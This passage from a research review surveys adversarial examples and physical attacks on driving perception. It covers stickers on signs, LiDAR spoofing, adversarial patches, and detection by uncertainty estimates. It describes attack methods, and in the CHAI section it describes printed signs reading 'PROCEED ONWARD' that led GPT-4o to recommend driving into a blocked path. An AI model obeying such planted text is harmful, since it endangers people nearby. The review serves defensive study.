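Researchers have recently also looked for a cause inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions of different features then overlap, so activating one partly activates others. Suppose ten unrelated features each overlap with "no passing" by 0.2. Raising each of them by 0.3 raises the evidence for "no passing" by 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6, even though the sign itself has not become more like a no-passing sign.

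Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. The attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had as many internal dimensions as classes, the features no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

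The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When researchers reduced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier to two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and treats superposition as a serious candidate for the main explanation.

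### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts disagree about what an adversarial change contains. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it contains real evidence for the wrong class that people don't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes this as a purely data-based view of vulnerability. In the superposition account, the change can consist of unrelated features that affect the answer only because of how the network stores them. The relabelling experiment supports the first view for the changes it used, but Nakkiran's examples show that some changes contain no evidence for the wrong class.

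Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether it overlaps with other features. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone would not explain why the entire set of inputs for a class shrinks in robust networks.

Other differences between the explanations are smaller than they look. Stevinson and colleagues accept that near-linear behaviour lets gradient attacks work, and they use superposition to explain which directions are sensitive. A network could also learn fragile features from its data, store them in overlapping directions and respond to them almost linearly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* leaves open whether the vulnerability comes mainly from geometry, from real data or from the networks,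 and no experiment described here separates all three.

### Attacks on detectors and segmentation networks

Mądry and colleagues tested classifiers, but the attacker's problem has the same form for any perception model with a differentiable loss. An attack on a detector uses a different loss because a detector can fail in more ways than a classifier.

An attack that hides an object has to lower the confidence of every candidate box covering it below the detector's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three candidates cover a pedestrian with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the attack lowers only the first to 0.4, the other two stay above the threshold and the detector still returns a box for the pedestrian. An attack can invent an object by raising just one candidate above 0.5 in an empty part of the scene. It can mislabel an object by leaving the box in place and changing the class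 scores, for example from "person" to "pole". An attack that only maximises the total loss can produce any mixture of these errors.

A car may brake needlessly if an attack makes it detect an obstacle that isn't there. Attacks that hide objects from the car or make it mislabel them have the same effects as the accidental errors described earlier.

In segmentation, every pixel has its own label and its own loss, and an attack usually tries to raise the sum or average of these losses. An attack that reaches a higher loss may still change fewer labels, because the loss can keep growing at pixels that are already wrong. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 at such a pixel adds 4.6 to the sum. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 at another pixel adds only 0.4, but with two classes this changes the pixel's predicted label.

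The attacker also has only one image with which to influence every output pixel. Each input value affects many of these pixels, so a change that helps the attack in one place can hurt it in another. Attacking only a chosen region avoids some of this conflict. Erasing one pedestrian from the output barely changes the overall accuracy, as with the sleigh labelled "road", so evaluators need to count missed objects as well as wrong pixels.

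### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third on the second half. The table shows the errors on test digits altered to fool the first network.

| Change to the digits | Errors of a second network, same training images | Errors of a third network, other training images |
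|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transfer poorly because they barely cross the first network's boundary between classes. When enlarged, they fool the third network in 43% of cases, although the two networks share no training images. Changes that exploited a quirk of one network's parameters or training images would not transfer so often. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) concludes from transfer that adversarial examples exploit the data distribution or the learning process. The digit experiment alone cannot show which, because the networks share a general design and training method as well as a data distribution.

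Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on relabelled images made with one source network. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the source network's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks of the same design from different starting points and varied how strongly the input features were correlated. When the features were uncorrelated, the networks arranged them differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. The rate rose to 33% with correlations between pairs of features and 98% with correlations across all of them. In this setting, a shared design and training method led to little transfer unless the data also had correlated features. Real images have many such correlations,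 but these networks were far simpler than a perception model.

Goodfellow and colleagues instead suggest that different networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a deep network and a linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The rate was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds to distance rather than direction.

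Transfer makes black-box attacks possible, since an attacker who does not know a network's parameters can compute the change on a substitute. It also weakens the protection gained by combining several similar networks. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed in their random starting points and training order. Examples made for only one of the twelve still caused an error rate of 87.9% for the whole group, close to the 91.1% for examples made against all twelve.

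### Natural images that fool networks

Unaltered photographs can also cause confident errors. EfficientNet, for example, mislabelled test pictures as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall". A developer can find such photographs without knowing the network's gradients, by collecting the ones it misclassifies. If a network misclassifies 1% of a million photographs, the collection will contain 10,000. Because the collection contains only failures, the network's accuracy on it is zero, and that accuracy doesn't indicate how often the network fails in use.

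An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it correctly classifies a nearly identical original. The difference between the two may mean nothing to a person. Other failures, such as the cow on a beach, usually come from the gaps and accidental cues described earlier.

The two can still share a cause. If networks rely on fragile features, a natural picture may contain a misleading feature by accident. But random noise practically never produces a complete attack pattern. In the linear example above, the noise would have to cause a shift 388 times the typical one.

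Some failures involve images with no recognisable object. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier images of random noise, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a score above 0.5. Salvatore and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found noise-like images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" far more strongly than ordinary photographs match simple descriptions. They found others that matched a string of random letters just as strongly. These images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because a person sees nothing in them that the network could have recognised correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to reject all of the random noise, but changing the noise by a single gradient step fooled it again.

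## Adversarial objects on real roads

An attacker can edit the pixels of a stored image directly. On a road, the attacker has to change something in the scene, such as a sign or a poster, or interfere with a sensor from outside. Attacks that nearly always work on stored images often fail on roads, and researchers disagree about how much danger remains.

### What a physical attack must survive

The network receives less detail of a pattern from further away. If a camera shows a 60 cm sign as 60 pixels wide from 10 metres, the same sign is only 20 pixels wide from 30 metres, and a 3 cm sticker on it is one pixel wide. A fine pattern can therefore work close to the sign but vanish at a distance. A slanted view also makes the sign narrower, and other objects can hide part of it.

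Light and printing change the colours. If a cloud dims the scene by 10%, a pixel value of 200 falls to 180, a shift ten times the 2-step budget in the earlier digital example. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Finally, the attack has to keep working as the car approaches. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, and a camera at 10 frames a second takes about 22 slightly different pictures in that time.

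Most attackers compensate by making the change visible, for example with a printed adversarial patch. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use a common method for making patches robust, called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates K different views of each candidate patch and minimises the average loss:

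(1/K) · Σ L(Tₖ(patch))

Tₖ is one simulated change, such as a shift or a change in brightness, and L is low when the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Suppose one patch has a loss of 0 in one view and 4 in four others, while a second patch has a loss of 1 in all five. Their average losses are 3.2 and 1, so the method selects the second patch, which works moderately well in every view.

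### From altered stop signs to sensor fusion

In 2018, researchers put stickers on a stop sign that made a network classify it as a speed limit sign. *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2021) summarises the dispute over whether such signs would fool a moving car. Lu and colleagues argued that they would not, because the car examines the sign again at every time step. Another group then showed that some adversarial examples still worked. Around the same time, Brown and colleagues showed that printed patches could fool image classifiers, and later studies extended patches to detectors and segmentation networks.

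A LiDAR unit measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return, so a pulse from an attacker's laser can register as a point where nothing exists. Interference can also remove real points. The attacker has to hit a small sensor on a moving vehicle, which is much harder than attaching a sticker to a sign. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that tracks the sensor and aims automatically, to study attacks at high speed and long distance. They report removing objects from the LiDAR view of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h. For safety, they limited the speed to 5 km/h and worked at night on a closed private road when they tested the removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system.

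*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that use flat mirrors instead of a laser. The mirrors redirect a LiDAR unit's own beams, which can add objects to its view or remove them. The attacks disrupted object detection in Autoware, and the study used the CARLA simulator to test different mirror arrangements.

LiDAR interference can also make a car miscalculate its position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors above 4.2 metres, more than a typical lane width, for three common localisation algorithms in tests on real ground vehicles. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report that conventional interference often fails in cities and indoor spaces, where the LiDAR has many distinctive features to match. They designed false points that change over time and succeed more often in such places. They also found that a car can detect the attack by comparing its LiDAR position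 estimate with data from its motion sensors.

Combining a camera with LiDAR should make attacks harder, but an attacker may still succeed by fooling only the LiDAR. One common design, late fusion, accepts an object when the LiDAR box, projected onto the camera image, overlaps sufficiently with a camera box. This overlap is a weak check on distance, because a camera measures direction much better than distance. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead and an attacker creates a false LiDAR car of the same size 50 metres away in the same direction. In the image, the false car is 0.8 times as wide and as high as the real one, so the intersection over union (IoU) of their boxes is 0.64. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the match and could place the car 10 metres too far away.

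The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that exploited this kind of ambiguity. The attack compromised all eight perception algorithms they tested, including some that combined camera and LiDAR. In 2021, Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors at once with 3D-printed objects, and every fusion-based detector they tested missed the objects.

Researchers have studied attacks on sensor fusion much less than attacks on single sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, of which 41 altered the sensor input and only six attacked the fusion step. Most used datasets or simulation, and only some included physical tests. Khan and colleagues also simulated their own attack, which combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points. The attack created phantom objects that the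 fusion system accepted with high confidence, but the researchers did not test it on a vehicle.

### Tests on four commercial cars

The most direct evidence about cars on the market comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; for the NDSS 2025 security conference). The researchers tested four recent car models from popular US brands to see whether printed stickers could stop them from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign.

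The team reproduced three published hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a sign: RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Because the cars' networks are secret, the researchers computed the stickers for each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them transferring to the cars. This gave six attacks for each combination of car and sign. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one kind each, so there were five combinations and 30 tests.

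The researchers drove each car past the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, and repeated every test three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Car and sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car stores signs it has detected |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
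| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 tests. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had previously fooled one unidentified commercial car, but it failed against all four cars here.

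Both successful attacks affected Car 2's stop sign function, and each worked in all three runs. One was an RP₂ attack, for which the original paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. For this function, a commercial system was more vulnerable than the academic models in that paper. Wang and colleagues reported the results to the manufacturers but did not publish which car was which.

Three runs are too few to measure the reliability of any single attack. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the car examines the sign many times on each approach. More runs would also have taken so long that the lighting would have changed.

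The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them. Other models from the same brand may use different software.

### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

The last column of the table shows a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past. To test for this, the researchers showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

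With this design, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack, which makes a car detect a sign that does not exist, has to succeed only once. If the chances at different moments are independent, the probabilities are

P(hidden) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − qₘ)

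where pⱼ and qⱼ are the success rates of the two attacks at moment j. Suppose there are 20 moments. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Wang and colleagues used this method to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks from measurements of printed stop signs up to 30 metres away. They divided a car's approach to the sign into segments, estimated a success rate for each, and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of detection times. The table compares the share of frames in which the sign was hidden with the calculated probability that a car would miss it throughout the approach.

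| Attack | Known network, frames | Known network, whole approach | Transfer to six networks, frames | Transfer to six networks, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack's average success rate over frames can be misleading. Against the known network, RP₂ hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would therefore probably register this one shortly before reaching it.

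SIB also has an appearing version. Against the known network, its hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack, but over a whole approach the appearing attack has the higher calculated success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%. Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so this advantage remains a prediction.

The independence assumption leaves out the correlation between successive frames, which show the same sticker to the same network in similar light. If all 20 moments shared the same outcome, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Positive correlation makes hiding easier than the formula predicts and appearing harder. The real probabilities probably lie between those for independent and fully correlated frames, and the all-or-nothing results on the four cars suggest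 that the correlation is strong.

Speed also matters, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the detector had one independent chance per second and the attack hid the sign 90% of the time, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% at 30 mph. The rooftop tests may therefore understate how well hiding attacks work at normal speeds, although motion blur could make the sticker less effective.

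Spatial memorisation does not fully explain the cars' resistance. Car 1 did not store signs, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were against a car that stored signs. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation only as one potential major factor. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors may matter as much, but researchers cannot check this without access to the commercial software.

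### Driving models that use language

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and return text, such as a scene description and a recommended action. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tests three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend driving on. In another, a patch on a highway billboard is meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

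The researchers assumed that the attacker could query a model but not see its parameters. They started from random noise, tried small variations and moved towards those that brought the model's answer closer to the sentence they wanted. Each patch took about 6,000 queries. At the crosswalk, patches made for the model being tested led it to recommend the dangerous action in 71.7% to 84.4% of frames. Patches made for a different model succeeded in 58.3% to 72.1%. Combining the outputs of several models reduced the success rate only to between 58% and 64%, so adding a second model of this kind would offer limited protection.

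*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, an earlier study by the same group (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), used the same scenes and models. Attack success rates over both scenes ranged from 73.5% to 76.0%, while the rate of dangerous recommendations without a patch was 3.8% to 6.3%. The attacks lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, at two frames a second, so a system that ignores brief errors might not filter them out.

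These figures are hard to apply to real roads. Each result in the transfer study comes from five simulated drives with 8 to 12 frames each. The simulated variations were small, with shifts of up to five pixels, brightness changes of up to 10% and slight changes in contrast. Nobody printed the patches. The baseline drives had no patch, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect an ordinary bright advertisement would have caused. Results also vary considerably between experiments. For OmniDrive at the crosswalk, one study reports 71.8% and the other 84.4%.

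The earlier study argues that vulnerabilities found in simulation transfer reliably to physical systems, but the results on commercial cars give reason to doubt this. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also argues that physical attacks designed for conventional vision modules are difficult to transfer to vision-language systems. It proposes a camouflage pattern optimised for those systems instead, and reports a 30% improvement over earlier attacks on its own measure.

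In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs using a small robot car. The signs carried readable instructions, such as "PROCEED ONWARD", and an optimisation procedure chose the words jointly with visual features such as colour. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often each model's output was to proceed, given photographs from the car's camera taken in different positions and lighting.

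| Model | No sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, sometimes noted that driving on could cause a collision but recommended it anyway because of the sign. Unlike in the case of the altered traffic signs, the model reads the text correctly, but it wrongly treats a stranger's sign as an instruction. Better text recognition would not fix this and might make such attacks easier. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's better text recognition is why their signs worked better on unfamiliar images with it than with InternVL2.5. The experiment used a small robot indoors, so the success rates do not carry over directly to a full-size car on a road.

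### How much rare successes matter

The commercial tests support the view that laboratory results overstate the danger. Researchers usually choose the network, the viewing conditions and the measure of success, and an attack can have a high average success rate over frames even when a car would still detect the sign. An attacker could also simply remove a stop sign, which would affect human drivers too. A car with a map of stop signs could detect that one was missing. The rooftop tests could not measure this protection because no map included the temporary signs.

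But the 6.67% is an average over cars, signs and attacks, so the chance that a particular car will miss an altered sign may differ from it. For Car 2's stop signs, two of the six attacks worked in every trial. The average also includes stickers that failed, which an attacker could discard in favor of one that works. If thousands of cars use the same software, that sticker could affect all of them.

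The results give Car 2's manufacturer a good reason to treat its stop sign function as defective, but they do not support the claim that a few stickers can keep commercial cars in general from recognizing signs. How serious the defect is depends on what the car does when it recognizes a stop sign. Wang and colleagues measured only what the car displayed, and an attentive driver can still see the real sign and stop. The same error would be much more dangerous in a car that relied on its camera to stop by itself.

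Researchers staged every attack described in this section, so these experiments cannot show whether anyone has used one maliciously on a public road. Khan and colleagues cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this total does not show whether any of them involved an attack. Investigators might also overlook an attack unless they found the altered sign, because the car's log can be the same whether a sticker made the car miss the sign or it missed the sign by accident.

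## Whether uncertainty estimates reveal adversarial examples

If adversarial examples had high epistemic uncertainty, a car could use the same alarm for the unfamiliar ice warning and the altered 30 km/h sign, and its developers would not have to anticipate every kind of attack. The argument for such an alarm has three premises: adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution, epistemic uncertainty is higher there, and the difference is large enough for a threshold to separate attacked images from normal ones. Early experiments supported this argument, but later ones revealed exceptions to each premise, and an attacker who knows about the alarm can search for them.

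### Early experiments on handwritten digits

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, attacked networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and averaged ten MC dropout passes for each prediction. A single-step attack changed each pixel value by up to half its range. An ordinary network with the same design gave wrong labels with high confidence, even for a 7 that was still easy to read. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but the entropy of their average prediction was high and kept rising as the change grew.

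Li and Gal then altered images of every digit except zero, in many small steps, to make the networks label them "0". After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. When they became confident, the altered image looked much like a real zero, so a person might have given it the same label.

The entropy of the average prediction reflects both noise and missing knowledge, so these results do not show which of the two increased. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, also measured mutual information, the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between models. They attacked four kinds of Bayesian network on the same digits, using the gradient of the average of 100 sampled predictions. Entropy, mutual information and the share of samples that disagreed with the most common label all rose with attack strength,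 including when the attack came from a separately trained ordinary network.

Accuracy still fell rapidly in these tests, so the uncertainty estimates could at best flag the errors. Random noise raised uncertainty similarly. Rawat and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks process both adversarial changes and noise as departures from the training data. An alarm based on these estimates would therefore not distinguish an attack on a car from a noisy camera.

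### Whether attacked images leave the training distribution

Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so most adversarial examples plausibly lie outside the training distribution, though perhaps only just outside it. A small attack can change the pixels in a picture of a sign less than ordinary brightening does, so an uncertainty estimate based on pixel distance would flag the brightened picture before the attacked one.

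Li and Gal acknowledge that some attacks keep images close to the training data by changing them as little as possible. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues raises a further difficulty because it suggests that a small change can add real features of the wrong class. An altered 30 km/h sign could therefore resemble an ordinary no-passing sign to the network.

Uncertainty also does not always rise outside the training distribution. One of the four networks in Rawat and colleagues' study was highly confident about two kinds of meaningless noise whose pixel statistics matched those of the training images. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) tested how well uncertainty measures from deep ensembles of ten networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images in 16 pairs of image collections. A purely epistemic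 measure did best in only one pair. In the other 15, the best measure included the uncertainty of the predictions themselves.

### When attacked images look more certain than normal ones

Schweighofer and colleagues also tested the same kind of ensemble on adversarial examples, and the results depended on the attack. They attacked a single network, changing pixel values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and kept only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

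After a single-step attack, the attacked network's predictions had higher entropy than on the original images. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose even more clearly, and it separated attacked from original images better than the epistemic measures did. After projected gradient descent, the attacked network's entropy was lower than on the original images, so an alarm based on it would have flagged original images before attacked ones. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction was still slightly higher than on the original images, but the epistemic measures now separated attacked from original images best.

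The reversal occurs because the attack maximises the score of the wrong class. Suppose the sign reader gives a clean 30 km/h sign a score of 0.95 for the correct class and 0.05 for "no passing", an entropy of 0.29 bits. As an attack lowers the correct score to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit. If the attack continues until "no passing" scores 0.98, the entropy falls to 0.14 bits, about half its original value. A single step often ends near the boundary between the classes, where uncertainty is high, but repeated steps can go well beyond it.

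*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) found the same pattern using MC dropout with 50 passes. Uncertainty peaked near the point where the label changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. The paper also compared this estimate with a "closeness" score, which measures how well an image's internal features fit the predicted class. The table shows how well each measure separated attacked MNIST digits from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and an AUROC of 50 is chance.

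| Attack | Epistemic, budget 0.12 | Epistemic, budget 0.30 | Closeness, budget 0.12 | Closeness, budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 84 | 85 | 59 | 91 |
| Repeated steps | 93 | 60 | 77 | 98 |
| Projected gradient descent | 93 | 63 | 75 | 98 |
| DeepFool | 89 | 91 | 63 | 97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97 | 98 | 88 | 98 |

With the larger budget, epistemic uncertainty barely detects the two attacks that keep altering the image after the label has changed. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, which probably explains why the model remains uncertain about its images and they are easy to detect. Testing only with DeepFool would make the detector look much better than it is.

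The closeness score compensates for this weakness, and a combination of all the measures reached at least 94 for every attack at the larger budget. However, Tuna and colleagues trained the model used for this score on images altered by one of the attacks in the table, and none of the attacks was designed to fool the score.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting multi-step attacks from epistemic uncertainty rose from 82 to 89 when the perturbation budget doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. This does not necessarily mean that the attacked images became more uncertain. The final detector is a logistic regression that learns from labelled attacks whether high or low uncertainty is suspicious, so it can also flag images that look unusually certain.

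Schweighofer and colleagues tested treating low rather than high entropy as suspicious. The attacked network's own entropy then became the best detector of projected gradient descent attacks. They reject this as a defence because it depends on knowing that the attack has made the network overconfident. An attacker could evade this detector by keeping the entropy close to its original value. It would also be hard to use in a car, since many clear, familiar signs produce very low entropy too.

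### Why an attacker can make the models agree

Epistemic measures did best against projected gradient descent in Schweighofer and colleagues' test, but the attack targeted only one of the ensemble's ten networks, so the other nine could reveal it by disagreeing. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results from an attack on the ensemble's average, because adversarial examples transfer well between networks of similar design. They did not test this, though, and an attack on the average works directly against the disagreement the detector relies on.

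Suppose a car has five sign readers and raises an alarm when their mutual information reaches 0.5 bits. An attacker designs a change to a 30 km/h sign using only the first reader. The change transfers to two others, and the five scores for "no passing" are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05. The mutual information is 0.64 bits, so the alarm goes off. If the attacker designs the change using all five readers and the scores are 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, the mutual information is only 0.004 bits, so the alarm stays off.

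An attack that makes the average prediction confident enough also reduces disagreement among the members, because mutual information, which measures that disagreement, cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If the average score for the wrong class is 0.99, this entropy is 0.08 bits with two classes and at most 0.13 bits with the 43 classes of the German traffic sign collection. All the members must be nearly certain of the same wrong label, and a mutual-information threshold above these values will miss the error.

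An ensemble is harder to attack than a single network because one change to the input has to fool several networks at once. How much harder depends on how similar the networks are. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked all twelve members of an ensemble, they usually succeeded, but they did not measure whether the members disagreed.

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for adversarial examples that a model would mislabel with high confidence and with uncertainty no greater than for the original input. They used a Gaussian process classifier, which bases its predictions on similarity to its training examples and whose uncertainty changes smoothly with the input. Each task had only two classes, such as threes and eights or sandals and sneakers.

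The search succeeded for every input, although the confidence often fell just short of the required 0.95. Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no additional change to the images. For threes and eights, the average change per pixel was 0.030, compared with 0.029 in a search for high confidence alone. For ones and nines, it was 0.053 in both searches.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to a Bayesian neural network they had not used in the search. It misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty, but it was generally uncertain about its errors on images from a standard attack on an ordinary network. An attacker may therefore not need access to the car's own uncertainty estimate if a substitute model has learned a similar one.

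Grosse and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. Their tasks were very small, and they trained the Gaussian process on only 750 examples, so the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could do the same to a large perception model. But anyone who claims that a defence stops every attacker has to explain why this search would fail against it.

Other kinds of detector have had the same problem. Tuna and colleagues describe a defence by Meng and colleagues that rejects suspicious images, then tries to remove any adversarial changes from the rest. It worked against several attacks in the original tests but later proved vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. Success against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who can study it before choosing a method.

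### Whether Bayesian networks resist attacks

In theory, an ideal Bayesian network might not need a detector for some attacks. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) studied the limit of unlimited data and very large networks. They traced vulnerability in this limit to real data filling only a lower-dimensional surface within the space of possible inputs, and proved that the full Bayesian average over networks resists gradient-based attacks.

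Training constrains how the networks respond to changes along the surface of real images, but it does little to constrain how they respond to changes that leave the surface. Each network may be highly sensitive to such changes, but in a different direction. If the gradient for one pixel value is 0.3 in one network and −0.3 in another, the average is zero, so it doesn't show the attacker which way to change that pixel. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the argument by showing that the average gradient can vanish even when every network is vulnerable.

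The result depends on this cancellation being complete. Suppose the gradients of N networks for a pixel value have a typical size g, an average of zero and a correlation of ρ with one another. The typical size of their mean is then

g · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If ten networks have uncorrelated gradients of size g at a pixel, their mean gradient is still about 0.32g. If the gradients have a correlation of 0.1, the mean does not fall below about 0.32g however many networks are added. In either case, an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient changes the pixel by the full step. Adversarial changes made for one network also affect separately trained networks, which suggests that their gradients are often correlated.

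When the gradient is zero, a very small change to the input has almost no effect on the loss, but a larger change can still cause an error. An attacker could find such a larger change without using the Bayesian network's gradient, for example by transferring it from another model.

Carbone and colleagues report that Bayesian networks combined high accuracy with resistance to gradient attacks in experiments on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. For some networks, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that Li and Gal describe as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks.

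Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, reached the opposite conclusion about real networks. They attacked several current kinds of Bayesian network, including ones trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and found them highly vulnerable even to fairly simple attacks. The attacks disrupted both label prediction and the use of uncertainty to detect adversarial examples and changes in the meaning of the input. They also found conceptual and experimental mistakes in earlier work that had claimed that Bayesian networks are inherently robust.

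These experiments undermine the inference from the theorem to networks that developers can train. They do not refute the theorem itself, since no real network meets its conditions. Better approximations would not obviously prevent the failures, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not.

Independent results also suggest that Bayesian classifiers are vulnerable. In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021) report that a standard attack with full knowledge of the model reduced a Bayesian classifier's accuracy from 89.6% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 0% on MNIST. After training on altered images, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 1.4% under attack.

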